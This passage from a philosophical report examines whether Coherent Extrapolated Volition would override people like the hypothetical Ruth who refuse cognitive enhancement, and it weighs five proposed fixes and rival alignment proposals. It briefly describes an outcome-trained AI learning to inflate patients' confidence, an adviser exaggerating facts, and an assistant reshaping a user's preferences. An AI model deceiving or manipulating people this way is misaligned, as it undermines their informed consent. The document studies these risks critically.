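This rule could turn a standpoint effect into an instruction. In the earlier example, ten informed people would refuse the treatment by one point and ten would accept it by one point, so at first the machine has nothing to act on. Suppose that extrapolating farther adds ability, and that each unit of ability raises everyone's approval by half a point. Once the machine has added more than two units, all twenty accept and the search can stop. If each unit lowered approval by half a point instead, the search would end with twenty refusals. The rule therefore amplifies any effect that the upgrades have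 on everyone, though it has no built-in preference for enhancement.

Yudkowsky requires that such a search try only a few options, that it not force agreement where none exists, and that a Last Judge check that the answer makes sense. These conditions would prevent some abuses, but they probably wouldn't reveal that the upgrades had caused the agreement. All twenty people would sincerely want the treatment, and the answer might look sensible to the Judge.

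If the machine did find nothing coherent and stopped, the effects still wouldn't be neutral. Real people would go on developing treatments, and Ruth's relatives would decide for themselves whether to take them. Ruth would be safe from an instruction based on a simulated version of her, but a man dying of old age who wanted more time would get no help from the machine.

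## Changes that would make the procedure fairer to people who refuse enhancement

A designer who accepted these criticisms could still try to repair CEV. Five changes would each make it harder for the machine to overrule a person's refusal because a smarter version of her disagreed. One, asking the improved self for advice, follows Railton, and another, giving objections extra weight, is Yudkowsky's own idea. This report suggests the other three, one of which, letting people choose their own improvements, extends a clause of CEV.

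### Run the corrections and the upgrades separately

CEV would correct Ruth's factual errors and increase her ability in a single extrapolation, so nobody could tell which change had altered her answer. The machine could instead extrapolate four versions of her: one as she is, one with only her errors corrected, one with only the extra ability, and one with both. It would then report where they disagreed.

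Running the extrapolation separately with and without an added ability answers the objection to the procedure, because it shows when a person's choice depends on having that ability. In the earlier invented example, a single run would show only that Ruth accepts the treatment, whereas separate runs would show that she accepts it only with the added ability.

The version with extra ability but no new facts also helps show whether Ruth's change of mind is a correction. If the ability raises her approval by two points whether or not she knows the facts, she may just have come to like being clever. If it raises her approval only when she also has the facts, she is probably using it to understand them, and her change of mind looks more like a correction. Neither pattern is proof, because with a better imagination she might realize something true about life after the treatment even without new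 facts.

Finding that the four versions disagree doesn't settle which one the machine should follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about ordinary preferences, which it describes as layered, with no clear way to tell which layer has authority. A cautious rule would be to leave the decision to the actual Ruth whenever the informed version and the cleverer version disagree. CEV offers a precedent, since it is supposed to leave options open when it can't predict humanity's course.

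The drawback is that the machine would sometimes fail to act when the cleverer self was right. The machine would also need someone to report to. Yudkowsky guesses that showing CEV's reasoning to the public would do harm, but the machine could report to the Last Judge alone. In the earlier example, in which extra ability made all twenty people accept the treatment, the Judge would learn that ten of them had refused it when they were well informed but had no extra ability.

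The change fails if the designer can't separate informing people from improving their abilities. Ruth may need a better memory to keep all the relevant facts in mind, so the designer has to decide how much memory counts as part of being informed. If the designer allows a lot, correcting her information would again involve enhancing her.

### Ask the improved self for advice

If the machine put Railton's question to the cleverer Ruth, she would have to say what the real Ruth should want, given the real Ruth's life. This answers one part of the procedure charge, that the cleverer Ruth would judge by her own new values. As Tubert's rule showed, the designer would also have to decide which of the real Ruth's desires the cleverer Ruth must accept.

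Advice also requires that the person receiving it be free to reject it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal assistant that would suit Ruth. When options are hard to compare, the assistant helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is better. A cleverer Ruth who followed this example might recommend neither accepting nor refusing enhancement.

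An adviser who did have a firm opinion might be tempted to deceive Ruth. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe a "paternalism loophole" in AI systems that developers train to produce good outcomes. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to keep it up, so a system that learned only from outcomes would learn to inflate their confidence. Similarly, an adviser sure that Ruth would benefit might exaggerate how much her relatives wanted her to accept. Kazeev and Phan propose making honesty a requirement that no benefit can outweigh.

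Even honest advice can go wrong when people's choices depend on each other. Suppose everyone in Ruth's family would prefer that nobody took the treatment, but would rather take it than be the only one left behind. If each person's adviser expects the others to recommend the treatment, it will recommend it too. Each person would get sensible advice, but the family would lose a way of life they all wanted to keep. A collective procedure could do better because it could act on their shared preference that nobody take the treatment.

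### Let people choose their own improvements

Under this change, each person would decide what counts as an improvement for them, and the machine would make only those improvements. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" already lets people exclude some of their desires, and the new rule would extend that choice to upgrades. Ruth could accept the medical facts and more experience of life but refuse the extra neurons, while someone else could ask for as many as the machine could simulate.

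Letting people choose how they are extrapolated answers the objection to the procedure and comes closest to treating rival ideas of wisdom equally, but it also lets them shut out facts they need. Yudkowsky imagines a stubborn man, Fred, who wants a diamond and refuses even to discuss the possibility that it is in box B, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled. It would be reasonable to correct people's factual mistakes when these bear on something they already care about, and to let them choose only whether their abilities and character are changed.

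The procedure should also let the actual Ruth choose which improvements she wants, or else a version of her who knows more but has the same abilities. If the machine first made her think faster and then asked, the faster thinking would influence whether she approved of it.

Her choice may still reflect pressure from other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences adapt to what is available and that oppressive social norms can shape them. If Ruth's family had taught her that cleverness was unbecoming in a woman, a rule of never questioning her choice would preserve the effect of that teaching.

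People might also use their choice to gain influence. In the 2004 paper, a wish counts for more if people support it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, so someone could choose training that hardened their convictions. Yudkowsky would like his personal choices to affect the extrapolation without tempting him to manipulate his extrapolated vote. To prevent this, the machine could measure the strength of people's wishes before their chosen training, but it would then ignore any conviction they gained through careful thought.

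The change may not be feasible. Yudkowsky allows that the machine might be much better at predicting what share of a population would agree on something than at predicting what one person would want. If it couldn't extrapolate individuals separately, it couldn't honour each person's choice.

### Compare long lives without enhancement

The machine could also simulate people who grow wiser without becoming more intelligent. It might follow several possible Ruths to the age of ninety, with time to read, argue, raise children and care for the dying, and then ask each about the treatment. It would compare their answers with the cleverer Ruth's. The age limit matters because a life far beyond the normal span would itself be an enhancement.

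Besides predicting what Ruth would think if her errors were corrected, the machine could predict what she would think after decades of experience without enhancement. This answers the procedure charge because the machine would treat long experience, as well as greater intelligence, as a source of wisdom. It is also relevant to the outcome charge, because a designer who expects wise people to want enhancement would have to consider wise people who are not enhanced.

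Suppose eight of ten simulated Ruths refuse the treatment, and the two who accept have both nursed a parent with a failing memory. The machine would need to compare the women's reasons rather than simply count their answers, because those two may have learned something that the other eight missed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that models built on preferences record what people choose but not why, which makes it hard to distinguish genuine progress from arbitrary change.

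Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's new preferences are better informed than their old ones when the change comes from learning or reasoning, but may not be when it comes from drift or a deliberate choice to adopt a new way of life. This applies whether Ruth gradually becomes set in her ways or becomes cleverer.

Simulating so many lives could also raise a moral problem, because the machine might have to model people in such detail that the models became people themselves. One of the questions printed with CEV is about this risk. Yudkowsky thinks approximate predictions may be enough, but worries that ruling out conscious simulations could systematically bias the results. CEV already has this problem, and simulating ten whole lives for each person would make it worse.

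The designer's choice of lives could also decide the result. Ten lives in convents would probably favour refusal, while ten careers in competitive research might favour acceptance.

### Give objections more weight than endorsements

Yudkowsky himself proposed making a coherent wish easier to oppose than to create. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) says that the initial dynamic should "listen carefully for 'no'" and should need less agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Enhancing everyone would steer humanity into such a range, so it would require broad agreement, and firm opposition could stop it.

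He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this might work. Suppose 90 people mildly favour a plan to give everyone, including Ruth's community, a better memory, and 10 people strongly oppose it. If each supporter counts for 1 and each opponent for 3, the supporters win by 90 to 30. If the machine then multiplies objections by four, the opponents win by 120 to 90.

This rule partly answers the charge that the procedure is biased, because it limits the effect of any bias without removing it. If the upgrades made everyone favour enhancement, no objections would be left to weigh. The rule therefore works best when the machine also counts objections from people it has informed but not made cleverer.

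Later in the same text, Yudkowsky reclassifies this rule and his other rules about coherence and influence as "auxiliary dynamics", which makes them optional. They might appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they didn't make that dynamic too hard to replace. He worries that if people could easily block changes, humanity might never get far from the programmers' first solution. A requirement to compromise is particularly hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He therefore thinks that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

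This could leave Ruth without protection when humanity chose CEV's replacement, because a large majority could adopt a procedure that gave her community's objections no extra weight. A designer who wanted to protect her would have to put the rule back into the initial dynamic, which would make it harder for humanity to correct the programmers' mistakes.

The rule also strengthens objections to what Ruth wants. Many people might firmly object to her having an unenhanced daughter, a choice that troubled Yudkowsky in 2023, and giving their objections extra weight would help them stop her. Bioconservatives could likewise use their objections to deny treatments to strangers who wanted them.

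One solution would be to give extra weight only to people's objections to what happens to themselves. When Yudkowsky asked Rovner whether he wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him, Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky answered that this amounted to an individual procedure, which he had already rejected as a starting point. This solution also doesn't settle who may object on behalf of Ruth's future daughter.

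Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example of a more limited veto. Even if most users would enjoy an AI that wrote copyrighted stories, the copyright holders might still be able to block it, because they have a particular claim that the users lack. Ruth has a similar claim over her own brain. But designers would have to decide who has such claims before they counted anyone's objections. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that methods of combining people's judgments can settle whose views count or how to measure them.

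A fixed rule against treating anyone without their actual consent would protect Ruth more directly, and it could limit any target people gave the machine.

### What the changes would do for Ruth

| Change | Where it comes from | Effect in Ruth's case | How it could fail her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | This report | The informed Ruth refuses and the cleverer one accepts, so the choice stays with her | The designer counts extra memory as part of being informed |
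| Advice | Railton | Her adviser considers what suits a woman who wants to share her relatives' limits | The adviser expects her relatives to take the treatment and tells her to join them |
| Chosen improvements | This report, extending a clause of CEV | She accepts the facts and refuses the neurons | Her family has pressured her into her choice |
| Unenhanced lives | This report | Older Ruths show whether her attachment survives experience | The designer selects lives that lead to acceptance |
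| Extra weight for objections | Yudkowsky | Her community's firm opposition may stop a plan to enhance everyone | Other people's objections prevent her from having an ordinary daughter |

The separate runs would be the most useful first change, because they could show whether there was a bias to correct. If the informed and the cleverer versions of people nearly always agreed, the other changes would be less necessary.

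### Whether this puts a thumb on the scale

A transhumanist could object that the designer of these changes starts with the desired answer, that refusers should be safe, and keeps adjusting the procedure until it gives that answer. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since he writes that if you are considering tampering with CEV just to make sure it comes out "right", you may as well abandon it.

He calls one form of such tampering gerrymandering, which means searching acceptable procedures for one that suits you especially well. He allows a limited search among plausible definitions of what humanity wants, but only to find a coherent answer. Requiring that refusers be safe would add another condition, so searching for a procedure that met it would break his rule.

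The number of possible combinations makes the temptation worse. A designer who can include or omit each of the five changes can choose among 32 procedures, which gives the designer five bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky's limit of about three tries allows 1.6 bits, and he says that programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through even sixteen solutions. Running all 32 and picking the one that treated Ruth best would take about ten times as many tries as his limit allows.

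The objection is much weaker if the designer settles on the changes before seeing any results and defends them without mentioning which answer they favour. The designer can test such a defence by imagining someone in the opposite position. Tom wants the treatment, and would still want it if he knew all the facts, but a cleverer Tom would refuse it because he would find that his friends could no longer follow his conversation. Separate runs would protect Tom's acceptance as they protect Ruth's refusal, and so would a right to choose his own improvements. He could also ask for an adviser who took his actual circumstances into account. Comparing unenhanced lives would be fair to him only if the designer chose the lives without regard to their answers and didn't automatically prefer them to the cleverer Tom.

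Giving objections extra weight favours leaving things alone, which usually suits Ruth better than Tom. It would help Tom if a majority wanted to ban the treatment, because his objection to the ban would count for more. But if he wanted the machine to provide the treatment, the objections of people who opposed that would count for more.

Giving objections extra weight biases the procedure against enhancement, but a designer could openly defend this. A machine that wrongly holds back can often act later, whereas people it has wrongly enhanced may no longer want to return to their old lives. That is a good reason to be careful about changing minds, and it doesn't assume that enhancement is bad. But it does little for someone who will die of old age before the machine acts.

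The Last Judge can't take the place of these changes, because the Judge may only approve the outcome or stop it. Suppose the Judge sees a world in which the machine has ended most diseases but has also enhanced Ruth's community against its will. The Judge can't exempt the community and could prevent the enhancement only by giving up the cures too, so even a Judge who cared about refusers might approve the outcome.

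If the programmers responded to every "no" with a new procedure, a Judge could also manipulate the outcome by refusing until Ruth was safe. The limit on tries would prevent this, but it might also prevent the Judge from protecting her.

### Norms that people negotiate

Some proposals for what AI should aim at rely less on improved versions of people, but they may not remove the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that combining people's preferences may only relocate designers' value judgments. Giving up extrapolation could also relocate those judgments.

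Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how anyone could put CEV into practice. They want many AI systems that follow different norms according to their roles, and they reject the goal of aligning a single powerful AI with humanity's preferences. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. The people a system affects would negotiate its norms. Ideally, its makers could justify those norms to each of them on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, a standard from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

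For example, people might agree that a medical AI should never treat a competent adult who refuses. Ruth could support this norm to protect her way of life, Tom because he might want to refuse some other treatment, and a hospital to avoid lawsuits. They would not have to agree about enhancement, and nobody would need to simulate a cleverer Ruth. The proposal avoids a standpoint effect as long as the actual people do the negotiating.

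But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that when people haven't reached an agreement, or have left gaps in one, AI systems could follow norms that people *would* agree on. Predicting Ruth's side of such a bargain requires assumptions about how much she knows and how cleverly she argues. The designer then faces the same choice as in CEV, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't require the imaginary negotiators to be smarter than real people.

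The word "reasonably" could also hide a bias. If the other negotiators think that only a confused person would want to forget things, they may dismiss Ruth's objection as unreasonable. In real negotiations, enhanced people might also be much better at bargaining than she is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that groups who can't agree could run separate AI systems when these place little burden on others, which would give her some protection.

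Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with harmful values may end in agreement on those values. They would therefore set some standards in advance.

### A floor that extrapolated wishes cannot override

Kazeev and Phan write mainly about how to train current AI systems. They propose a "floor" of standards that AI must meet whatever its users prefer. The floor's objective is competence, which they define as solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, they propose that AI adapt to people's different values.

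Kazeev and Phan contrast this floor with CEV, which they call "volitional all the way down" because the right answer is still defined by what humanity would want. If idealized people approved of some kindly deceptions, a machine that followed CEV would deceive. Kazeev and Phan's floor would rule this out, so the machine couldn't give Ruth the treatment by telling her it was a vitamin.

But the floor contains no right to refuse treatment. Lawfulness would protect Ruth where the law required her consent, but a legislature could change that law. Kazeev and Phan also define the rule of law mainly as applying rules predictably and uniformly, and a law that required everyone to take the treatment could be predictable. They say that AI need not carry out every lawful request, but that would not forbid it from treating her.

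Ruth's decision is probably what they call a legitimate tradeoff, in which no external test shows that one side is right. They also say the user's own goal determines how to measure competence. If Ruth's goal is to keep sharing her relatives' limits, a competent assistant will help her do that, even though her memory stays poor.

Kazeev and Phan defend the floor by arguing that standards such as competence and accuracy help achieve almost any set of goals. A common argument for enhancement is similar: intelligence helps you get whatever you want. Ruth is an exception, since a better memory would take away something she wants. Kazeev and Phan apply their argument to machines, so it doesn't imply that anyone should enhance her, but a designer used to thinking of competence as good for every purpose might overlook people like her.

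They also retain a limited kind of extrapolation, in which AI systems would learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences of their choices. This is close to "knew more" and doesn't require extra neurons, so the proposal mostly avoids the bias that added ability might cause. Its weakness for Ruth is that it barely addresses consent.

Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of the floor belongs to a particular tradition, but reply that the floor's standards depend on something outside anyone's preferences, as the truth of a factual claim depends on reality. This reply is convincing for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the list of standards is complete. Someone from Ruth's community might have put the right to be left alone ahead of competence.

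### Flourishing without an assumed endpoint

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They mention CEV as a forerunner but don't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Individuals and communities would still decide what a good life means for them. That life might include struggle and suffering, so Ruth could tell her assistant that needing other people was part of hers.

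They distinguish between guidance, where a user authorizes the system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their deeper goals, and imposition, where someone else defines or enforces those goals. Such guidance resembles the change that would let people choose their own improvements, with the advantage that real people would make the choice and could revise it.

Designers could still reintroduce a preference for improvement through how they judge success. Laukkonen and colleagues compare their proposal to a shift in psychology, which once concentrated on illness but later also studied strengths and virtues and how to enhance them "beyond normal levels". Like enhancement, that shift goes beyond what health requires, although it concerns wellbeing and character rather than memory or lifespan.

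Laukkonen and colleagues suggest several measures, including changes in people's autonomy, resilience and mastery of skills. One is whether an AI helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it without help. This sensibly discourages dependence on machines. But an assistant that pursued it too broadly might teach Ruth to remember birthdays without her sister's reminders and count this as progress. They also propose measuring people's sense of connection with others, which might show what she had lost. The result would depend on the weight given to each measure, and they acknowledge that when people's values fundamentally conflict, designing the AI means choosing between them.

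An assistant could also change what Ruth wants. *Constructive Alignment* warns that satisfying people's stated preferences is a poor test, because a system can pass it by shaping those preferences. If the assistant encouraged Ruth to grow for years, she might sincerely ask for the treatment. This would be much like a standpoint effect changing a simulated Ruth, except that the real Ruth might notice the change as it happened and switch the assistant off.
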